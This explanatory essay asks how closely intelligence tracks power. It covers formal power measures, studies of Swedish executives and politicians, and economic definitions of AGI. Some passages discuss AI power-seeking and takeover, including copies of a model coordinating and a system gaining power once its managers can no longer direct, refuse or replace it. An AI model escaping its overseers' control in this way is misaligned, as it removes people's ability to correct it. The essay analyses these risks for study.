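But someone had to win, and luck can make a winner look exceptional. Suppose 1,024 people compete for power in a ten-round knockout contest, and a coin toss decides each match. One of them will win ten times in a row, and his biographers could easily attribute that to his ability.

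If one contestant is more able than the rest and has a 60% chance of winning each round, her chance of winning all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is six times the 0.1% chance she would have with coin tosses, so victory is evidence of ability. But there is still a 99.4% chance that somebody else wins. If her chance in each round were 90%, she would win the whole contest about 35% of the time. How strongly a rise to power indicates ability therefore depends on how much ability affected each step, and historians can't rerun the 1920s to find out. Legg and Hutter's player who survives the deadly 13th round by failing to notice a pattern is an extreme case of the same problem.

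Keeping power for a long time is harder to attribute to luck. Stalin ruled from the late 1920s until he died in 1953. But those years weren't separate tests of his ability, because each year in office gave him more ways to remove anyone who might replace him.

A reader who replied to Patel asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argued that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter. Some of these traits may involve intelligence. Persuading a committee means choosing words that have the effect you want, and a machine that could do this well would deserve credit for it under Legg and Hutter's definition. Patel agrees that a digital mind could have a successful politician's skills and drives.

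Wanting power, on the other hand, is a goal and not an ability, and so is being willing to have your rivals shot. A colleague of Stalin's could have seen the same opportunity, understood it just as well and decided not to take it. Stalin's career is good evidence that he was an able politician, but it doesn't show that he was better at politics than everyone who wanted power less, and it is very little evidence of how he would have done at mathematics.

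### Measuring a position

Researchers have tried to define power precisely, mainly to study whether AI systems would seek it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They take a position, work out the best result anyone could get from it for each possible goal, and average over the goals:

Power of a position = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [best total reward from here − reward for already being here]

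The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this one's. The formula subtracts the reward for being in the starting position because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. Otherwise, the power of almost any position would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

In a simplified example that leaves out the steps, someone has to choose one of the outcomes available to her. We don't know what she will want, so we give each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The best of *n* outcomes is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.5 if there is only one. The table compares three choosers.

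| Outcomes available | Always finds the best | Can compare only two | Chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Turner and colleagues' measure corresponds to the column for the perfect chooser, which rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as the number of outcomes goes from one to four. It describes only the position, because the chooser is always the same. The differences between columns show the effect of skill. With four outcomes, a perfect chooser expects 0.8 and a random one 0.5. With only one outcome, as in a locked cell, both expect 0.5, so skill makes no difference.

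Suppose we know only that two people each get 0.67 on average. One may have two outcomes to choose from and always pick the better one, while the other may have four but be able to compare only two of them. Even a million results wouldn't show which person is which, because in both cases each result is the better of two random values. To tell them apart, we would need to know what else each could have chosen, or give them both four outcomes and see whose average rose to 0.8.

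Powerful people also tend to have better options, not just more of them. If every outcome open to a king is worth between 0.6 and 1, he can choose at random and still expect 0.8, which is as much as a perfect chooser expects from four ordinary outcomes.

How much power a position has depends on which goals we include. If the only goal we included were staying in the cell, the cell would be the most powerful position. Turner and colleagues prove that a position that offers everything another does and more has at least as much power under most ways of assigning value to the outcomes.

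### Power that depends on the person

Measuring power by what a perfect chooser could achieve can be misleading. Turner and colleagues point out that there is always some choice that would win you the lottery, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win it. They therefore define a second version of their measure, which uses the best plan the agent knows.

In their example, an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The right path leads to three, but two of them are hidden, and reaching each hidden one takes one exact action when the number of possible actions has ten billion zeros. If each outcome's value is random between 0 and 1, a perfect chooser should go right, where it can expect 0.75, compared with 0.67 on the left. An agent that will never find the hidden outcomes should go left, because it can expect only 0.5 on the right.

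The agent's power also grows as it learns, even if it stays where it is. Before it knows anything about the paths, it expects 0.5. Once it can reach the three easy outcomes, it expects 0.75, and if it could reach all five it would expect 0.83. In this version, intelligence is part of power, but only part, because an agent with a single possible outcome would expect 0.5 however much it knew.

Another measure, called *empowerment*, does not depend on the agent's mind at all. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines it as the most information an agent's actions could send through the environment to its own senses. In a simple world without chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and perceive. Someone who can walk into any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone in a locked room has 0.

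To calculate empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues ignore how the agent actually behaves. They compare this to removing whatever controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that remains. They suggest that money in a bank account and a chimpanzee's rank in its group are both valuable because they provide options. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no wine to open.

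By this measure, Stalin and the engineer who took over his office would have the same empowerment. Their empowerment might also be lower than we would expect, because the measure includes only effects that the agent can perceive. If frightened officials report a good harvest whatever the ruler does, his orders about farming add nothing to his empowerment.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the options are worth having. A panel that switches 1,000 colored lights on and off gives its user 1,000 bits of empowerment, while a panel with four buttons, one for each of the four things she might want, gives her only 2. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an AI assistant trying to maximize a person's empowerment can make this kind of mistake, favoring more options over more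 useful ones.

They compare it with a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which starts from a list of goals and estimates how likely the person would be to reach each one if she tried. The estimate uses a model of how she really behaves, so it reflects her skill as well as her position. The measure raises each probability to a power greater than 1, adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. If we square the probabilities, someone who is certain to reach either of two goals has 1 bit of power, and someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits. The second person scores lower despite having more goals within reach, because squaring gives more weight to goals that can be reached reliably.

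In simulations of small random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that these two measures and a third related one were correlated, but the measures ranked the same position highest only about half the time. Someone who says one person has more power than another should therefore say which kind they mean, as with intelligence.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure is based on results instead of options. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he returns to his idea of measuring, in bits, how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. Each halving of that share adds one bit.

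For example, suppose a city has 1,024 apartments for rent and a woman rents the fourth best for her purposes. Four of the 1,024, or one in 256, are at least as good, so she has achieved 8 bits. A richer man sends his assistants to see every apartment and takes the best, which achieves 10 bits.

In a comment on the post, Robin Hanson wrote that it wasn't clear what separated this from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he saw intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not the raw number of bits in any one domain. "Cross-domain" excludes a chess program that can do nothing else. "Efficient" is meant to address wealth, which is why he suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. The rich man got 2 more bits than the woman, but he used several people's time to get them.

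Yudkowsky soon gave up on this division, and blind search shows how badly it can mislead. Someone who looks at 1,000 options at random and keeps the best will typically get one from about the top thousandth, which is worth about 10 bits. Someone who looks at a million will get about 20. Both use the same mindless method, but dividing the bits by the number of options makes the second person seem about 500 times less intelligent.

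It would be better to take the bits an agent achieved and subtract the bits that a blind search with the same resources would have achieved. Both searchers would then score about zero, which seems right.

More generally, the score depends on what we compare the result with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes a *default distribution*, which describes what would probably happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Suppose a ruler gets a canal built that only one citizen in 1,024 could have got built. Compared with a random citizen, he has achieved 10 bits. But if half of all citizens would have got it built had they held his office, he has achieved only 1 bit compared with a random citizen in that office. Using other people in the same office as the default expresses the swap test in bits.

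None of this works unless we know what the agent wanted. Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking sequence. If a mind had wanted exactly that sequence, producing it would be a 30-bit achievement. He argues that we should credit an agent with a preference only if doing so helps us predict what happens next. Historians can easily make the same mistake by deciding afterwards that a successful ruler had planned everything that happened.

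### Correcting for position in practice

Yudkowsky says in *Optimization* that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal domains. Even a rough correction requires knowing the agent's goals, its options and what others would have done in its place.

Employers already carry out small swap tests on people. In an in-tray exercise, every candidate for a management job gets the same pile of letters and problems and the same amount of time. This removes differences in rank and money, but the exercise covers only an hour or two of paperwork, so it can't show who would keep a party's loyalty for twenty years.

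Another approach is to compare people's results after adjusting statistically for their wealth and position, but these may themselves be partly results of intelligence. If we compare Stalin only with others who could have held his office in 1935, we give him no credit for getting there. If we start the comparison in 1917, we give him credit for his political skill, but also for his luck and ruthlessness. If we start at birth, we also include his schooling and the chance that a revolution would happen during his lifetime. Any starting date leaves out some of the effects of intelligence or includes the effects of other things.

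AI systems are much easier to test in this way. Testers can give two models the same task, harness and budget, run each a thousand times from the same starting point, and average out luck. They can also keep the model and change its harness to see how much of its score comes from the tools and instructions around it.

But the line between mind and resources is less clear for AI than for people. A ruler can't buy a larger brain, whereas a company can run a model for longer or run many copies at once. A reader of Patel's post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue a shared goal in ways that people would struggle to prevent. A system's ability to work well with its copies seems to be part of its intelligence, but the number of copies depends on how much computing power someone pays for. A fair test would fix the amount of computing power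 and let each system allocate it.

Such tests are possible only for tasks that someone can set up and repeat. They don't help us interpret an AI system's effects in the world, where its position matters as much as a ruler's does. A model inside an app with a billion users can have enormous influence, while a better model that its developer hasn't released may have almost none. Profit has the same problem, since a company may earn more from the model it offers to more customers. To find out which model is more intelligent, testers would have to give both the same work under the same conditions and ignore how many people use them.

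## How closely intelligence and power go together

Stalin's career suggests that great power doesn't require the greatest intelligence, but one career can't show how closely the two usually go together. To measure this, researchers need test scores from many people, collected before anyone knew who would succeed.

### Test scores and later success

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) combines the results of dozens of studies that tested people and later recorded how they had done in life. A correlation of 0 means test scores don't help predict the outcome, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. The last column of the table gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score also does better, assuming scores and outcomes both follow bell curves.

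| Outcome | People studied | Correlation with test score | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 84,828 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Occupation | 72,290 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Income | 58,758 | 0.20 | 56% |

Test scores predict a person's income about as well as their parents' income does, with a correlation of 0.20 for each. Most studies still find that intelligence has an effect after adjusting for the parents' education, occupation and income, so the scores aren't just a sign of a wealthy family. But part of the link may come from the use of tests to select people. American colleges, for example, choose students partly by exams that correlate strongly with IQ, so a high score can itself lead to a better career.

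Money is only one source of power, and leading a group is closer to what most people mean by the word. Strenze lists a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and becoming a group's leader, and one of 0.33 between a leader's intelligence and the group's productivity. Intelligence has a correlation of only 0.07 with success in negotiation, which also seems useful for gaining power.

### Swedish executives, politicians and top earners

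Few people in these studies had much power. Sweden has better data on powerful people because, for decades, nearly every Swedish man took a two-day military examination at about 18. It included a cognitive test and an interview in which a psychologist rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched these results to the later careers of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom served as chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%.

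The Swedish executives stood out more for cognitive ability than for height, which doesn't fit Patel's suggestion that extreme power might correlate even less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to becoming a chief executive, giving the interview rating a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. An extra centimeter of height counted about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

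Patel's remark could still be true of heads of state, who are too few for a study like this. His broader point also fits the data, because the interview counted for nearly twice as much as the cognitive test. Fewer than one in five heads of large companies were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Even with all three traits combined, for every head of a large company there were more than 100 managers who had better traits than the median head but never got such a job during the seven years of the study.

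*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same examination to study Swedish politicians. On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations (each equal to 15 IQ points) above the average man, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. Family background explains only part of the difference, because politicians also scored well above their own brothers.

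In Sweden, political candidates who won seats had higher average IQ scores than those who lost. One reader of Patel's essay argued instead that a higher IQ can make a politician less successful, because voters respond better to instinct than to careful reasoning.

But the highest scorers weren't the people in charge. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the professions Dal Bó and colleagues compared. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but had some of the lowest leadership ratings. Members of parliament also outscored mayors, although Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

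In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages and cognitive ability of 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them, even though they earned twice the average wage of the top 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023).

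The plateau may not exist elsewhere. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) found none in similar Finnish data, where average ability rose even faster near the top. He and two colleagues later got the same result for more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They also found that men with the lowest scores were almost absent among top earners, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

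This disagreement is about the shape of the curve more than its height. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% were about one standard deviation above the median earner, which is not very different from the Swedish result. On the IQ scale, the Swedish groups come out close together:

| Group of Swedish men | Standard deviations above average | Approximate IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.68 | 110 |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 | 113 |
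| Median head of a large company | 0.95 | 114 |
| Men earning over €60,000 | 1 | 115 |

### Why the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent

Intelligence helps people gain power, yet the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. We should expect this whenever the two are only loosely related.

Suppose that intelligence and power both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3. These assumptions are only illustrative, because nobody has measured power on such a scale, but 0.3 is close to the leadership correlations above. To predict one quantity from the other in standard deviations, we multiply by the correlation. Someone 4 standard deviations above average in power, about one person in 30,000, would on average be 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 standard deviations above average in intelligence, which is an IQ of about 118. About 95% of people with that much power would have IQs between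 90 and 146.

The same calculation works in reverse. Someone with an IQ of 160, which is 4 standard deviations above the mean, should on average be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in power. That is more power than about 88% of people have, but far less than the leader of a country has.

Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains the pattern with a simple model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. A person's wealth is the sum of their two scores, divided by √2 to keep it on the same scale. Someone 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence but average in conscientiousness is 2.8 above average in wealth. Someone 3 above average in both is less intelligent but richer, at 4.2 above average. If wealth also depends on other factors, such as charisma, family connections and luck, the richest person is even less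 likely to be the most intelligent.

In this model, average intelligence keeps rising with wealth, even among the richest people. That can change when each success makes the next one more likely, as in a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. The most skilled agents already win most of the time, so early luck can't help them much. It can help moderately skilled agents a lot, and there are many more of them, so the lucky ones take most of the top places. The most successful agents can then be less skilled, on average, than the next most successful.

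This resembles the Swedish wage data, and Keuschnigg and colleagues think early luck and family resources have similar effects on real careers. The Finnish and Norwegian results show that these effects aren't always strong enough to produce a plateau. But the effects may be stronger in politics than in pay, because rulers such as Stalin can remove their rivals.

### Whether intelligence matters more for nations

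Patel thinks intelligence does more for a group's power than for an individual's. Trevithick died poor, but Patel argues that Britain could build an empire partly because it had so many people like him. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average test score matters much more to its prosperity than a person's own score matters to his income. Jones estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher pay for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average goes with about 6% higher income per person.

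His explanation is that intelligent people also benefit those around them. They tend to save more, which gives other people capital to work with, and to cooperate more in games where the same players meet repeatedly.

Some work also depends on everyone getting their part right. Suppose a product has ten parts, each made by a different worker, and fails if any part is faulty. If each worker gets the part right 90% of the time, the product works about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If one worker improves to 95%, output rises by less than 6%, so he can't expect a much bigger paycheck. If all ten improve to 95%, about 60% of the products work, which leaves over 70% more output to share.

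The mechanism is plausible, but the data on national IQ are poor. Jones and many others have used figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 countries and estimated the other 104 from nearby countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish institution for the developmentally disabled.

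In 2010 the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many with higher scores. They estimated the region's average IQ at about 82, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Even the higher figure is hard to interpret, because a test may not measure the same ability in people who have had little schooling or have never seen such a test. Rebecca Sear, who studies human populations, concluded in 2022 that national IQ datasets are neither accurate nor comparable between countries.

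Jones can point to better evidence from international school tests. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that countries whose students did well on them had faster economic growth. But it is hard to tell how much of the growth resulted from the skills these tests measure, since richer countries can afford better schools, food and medicine. Average scores can also change quickly. Terviö's figures imply that Finnish men born in the mid-1970s scored about six IQ points higher on the military test than men born in 1962, a rise far too fast for genetic change to explain.

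Test scores are also only one influence on a nation's wealth. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and the enormous gap in wealth between them today is due much more to how their governments ran them than to any difference in test scores. Jones may be right that intelligence benefits a group more than it benefits each member, but we can't tell from national IQ data how much more.

### Individual intelligence and culture

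Human dominance over other animals is probably the most common reason for thinking that intelligence brings power. In his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky responds to the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that guns are themselves a product of intelligence. Humans have no claws or armor, but they have walked on the moon, which he credits to their brains. He also counts social skills as part of intelligence, since they depend on the brain too.

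The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives more credit to culture, the knowledge and skills that people learn from each other and improve over generations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but they didn't prepare it in the local way to deal with an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died, while a companion survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills needed knowledge that had taken other people generations to acquire, not more intelligence.

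An experiment by the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) supports Henrich. They gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the chimpanzees about 36%. This suggests that a talent for learning from others sets young children apart.

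The comparison is imperfect because human reasoning keeps developing long after the age of two, and because the testers were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. Learning from others is also a mental ability, so Herrmann's result doesn't fully separate culture from intelligence. Growing up in a human culture isn't enough either, since the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky did so and still failed to master grammar.

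One way to combine the two views is to suppose that our ancestors needed enough intelligence for complex language, and that accumulated knowledge explains most of the rest of our advantage over chimpanzees. In that case, this advantage is poor evidence that a further increase in intelligence would bring a similar increase in power. Language models learn from human writing, so they can also build on earlier knowledge. Yudkowsky could reply that somebody still had to invent each new tool. An AI system that invented much faster than people could soon have knowledge far ahead of ours.

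### Whether more intelligent AI would be more powerful

The Swedish studies are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because they only compare people with other people. Several readers who replied to Patel argued that the differences in intelligence between people are very small compared with how far a superintelligence might exceed us. Similarly, height is a weak guide to who plays best among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall, but it would still give them a large advantage over a team of six-year-olds.

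One of these readers suggested that the gap between people and superintelligence might be more like the gap between people and lions. This could be right, but the comparison assumes the gap would be that large, and people's power over lions also depends a lot on culture. A correlation of 0.3 among humans is therefore no reason to expect a superintelligence to be weak, and no basis for estimating how powerful one would be.

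Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. He adds that developers are making AI smarter by training it on specific valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks isn't strongly correlated with power.

A critic replied that outcompeting and outthinking are similar, since Amazon beats its competitors partly by thinking hard, as an organization, about what to stock and how to deliver it. Another critic argued that the link between intelligence and power may be tighter for AI than for people, because the institutions that make AI smarter also put it to work in business, government and defense, while a brilliant person may never get such an opportunity.

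There is good reason to expect better AI to make somebody more powerful, but that somebody may be the company that runs it. If the company's managers can give the system orders, refuse its requests and replace it, they hold most of the power. The system would gain power of its own if the managers could no longer do these things, or if they relied on it so much that they never tried.

AI may also have an advantage in cooperation. A politician needs allies, who have their own goals and may turn against him. Patel's critics argue that a superintelligence could start more copies of itself instead, and that copies could share memories and communicate more easily than people. Jones's reasoning about groups applies here too. Training can't raise every factory worker's skill overnight, but an improved model can replace every copy of the old one at once, so all ten parts of the product would get better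 together.

But copies also share weaknesses. If a model overlooks a kind of error, a second copy checking its work will probably overlook it too. Copies don't always work towards the same goal, either. One copy may negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, each trying to get a better price at the other side's expense. Critics who expect copies to form a united group need to explain why their shared goals would outweigh their different instructions.

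Even a perfectly united group of copies would have to deal with people. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that stories about AI taking over leave out "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for everything that gets in the way of a plan. When Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022, he had a dictator's power, but he depended on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. People also learn to cheat systems that manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

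Elkus accepts that such cases don't refute the possibility of an AI takeover. Human rulers faced friction too, and some still gained enormous power. AI might even face less friction in some situations. A reader of Patel's essay imagined an election in which only one candidate could talk to every voter individually. That candidate could still lose, but would have a large advantage without being more intelligent than the other.

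### Goals that no intelligence can reach

More intelligence doesn't always help. In tic-tac-toe, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, so a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child. It couldn't predict the winning numbers in a fair lottery either.

Chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow exponentially, limit what intelligence can predict. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the first measurements would then keep forecasts useful for two more days, and making the measurements 1,000 times more accurate would add only about 20 days. A superintelligence could have far better instruments and still not know whether it would rain on a particular day next year. Human behavior may be partly chaotic too, which would make it impossible to predict exactly what a particular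 person will do years from now.

But an agent can often get what it wants without such predictions. A farmer who doesn't know when it will rain can build a reservoir, and a skilled pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it. Someone who can keep watching and correcting a system needs to predict only a short way ahead.

An agent in a competition only has to do better than its rivals, and they can't predict chaotic systems such as the weather either. Chaos makes it unlikely that any AI could follow a detailed plan for decades without changing it, but it doesn't prevent an AI from gaining a great deal of power over people.

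## Economic value as a measure of AI

A company can decide whether to buy an AI system without a theory of intelligence, as long as it knows what work the system can do and what that work is worth. Some companies that build AI judge it the same way. OpenAI's charter, for example, uses the term AGI for systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and for years the company's most important contract depended on whether it had built such a system.

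The definition is imprecise. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and "economically valuable" seems to leave out unpaid work such as raising your own children. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the date. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, so a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters would have outperformed people at most paid work, though few people would call it generally intelligent. As real machines took over farm work, food became cheaper and people moved into jobs the machines couldn't do. If AI has the same effect on office work, a growing share of the economy's value could come from work that AI still does badly.

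### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. That year, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under the AGI clause, OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access if it decided that the company had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology out of the sole control of one profit-driven company.

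A contract like this needs a way to tell when AGI has arrived. In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The companies hadn't published this term, but the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's documents for investors put the total at about $100 billion. Microsoft's share of that was $92 billion at the time. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same figure as Microsoft's target return, based on planning documents from early 2023 that were disclosed in court in May 2026.

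The board didn't have to wait for OpenAI to earn the money, although Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. The test still doesn't measure capability alone, because "could generate" has the same double meaning as "ability" in the argument about Stalin. The profit a model can generate depends on who owns it. OpenAI had a famous product and millions of users, while a startup with the same model and no customers could have expected much less profit.

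By June 2025 Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and OpenAI was refusing, according to Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AGI was in sight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as hype and proposed a much harder test, 10% annual growth in the world economy. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could still decide when it had reached AGI. Bostrom told TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI was the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chose to end its obligations to Microsoft.

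The companies changed this in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end the revenue-sharing agreement, but Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contract's definition of AGI hadn't changed.

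Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped relying on it. The terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 give Microsoft a non-exclusive license through 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI no longer had anything to do with the agreement, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

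The companies had other reasons to renegotiate. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) mentions that both wanted more freedom to make deals with others. Still, with billions of dollars at stake, they ended up preferring to base their agreement on a date rather than a definition.

### Exams, finished jobs and profits

The charter's definition, the profit threshold and Nadella's growth test measure different things. Suppose an accountant takes an exam in which she prepares a tax return from tidy records. Later she prepares one from a client's box of receipts, and he accepts it. Then she opens her own firm, which loses money because the rent is high and a competitor charges less. The exam tested whether she could do a typical paid task, and the client's acceptance showed that she could finish a real job to his standard. The firm's losses are weak evidence about her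 accounting.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that involve mostly computer work and account for a lot of American wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each. On 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

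The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A later version of the test ranks models against each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 1,861 on this version, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The ranking doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

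Each GDPval task comes with full instructions, but much of a real job is working out what needs to be done. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, they did worse. The grading is also partly subjective, since human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could finish whole jobs. It used 240 projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and video games, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

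The best system completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects, or six of them, in the same autumn that the best model came close to human experts on GDPval. The projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and many involved video or 3D models, which AI handled badly. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain may come from a better harness, in which a second AI agent criticized the work and sent it back for revision.

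Neither test includes physical work, teamwork or conversations with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests rise, but argue that a high score would not mean AI could take over a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees.

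### Why value comes apart from intelligence

Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the freelancers had charged for the projects each model completed. This changes the order of the models:

| Model | Projects completed | What freelancers had charged for them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 |

Grok 4 finished more projects than GPT-5 but would have earned less, so counting projects and counting dollars can rank models differently even on the same test. With so few successes, one project could reverse the result, so the table can't be used to judge which model is better.

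A high price doesn't mean a job needs a lot of intelligence. Freelancers charge for their time, and the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. AI can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but it still can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

Prices also depend on scarcity. The 240 projects cost $143,991 when people did them. If several AI systems could do each project for a few dollars, competition would push the price down towards that cost, and no system would earn close to $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues measure this fall in price and call it "autoflation". An ability can therefore become less profitable because more systems have it, even though each system is as capable as before.

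Law and trust also affect economic value. An AI system that diagnoses patients as well as a doctor can't earn a doctor's fee where the law requires a doctor's signature. A business may pay an accountant more than an equally accurate program because it can hold her responsible for mistakes.

Distribution can affect an AI system's profit more than anything else. Suppose a mediocre chatbot comes installed on 500 million phones and makes a profit of 10 cents a month from each, or $50 million in total. A brilliant scientific model that 20 laboratories each rent for $1 million a month brings in $20 million before costs, so the chatbot is the better system when measured by profit.

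### Business use, profits and productivity

Hong, Burnham and Bye observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Counting the businesses that use AI does little to explain this gap, because a firm that uses it to tidy up emails counts the same as one that has reorganized all its work around AI.

The money AI brings in doesn't necessarily go to whoever built the most capable model. Huxiu reports that Microsoft took in about $30 billion from its partnership with OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, $23 billion of it from selling computing power. OpenAI built the models, but The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the company was losing money when the $100 billion threshold became public in December 2024 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

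The effect of AI is hard to find in productivity figures because they cover the whole economy. Suppose that businesses using AI employ a quarter of all workers, and that AI makes those workers 4% more productive. National productivity would rise by 1%. Over four years, that would add a quarter of a percentage point a year, which other influences on productivity could easily hide.

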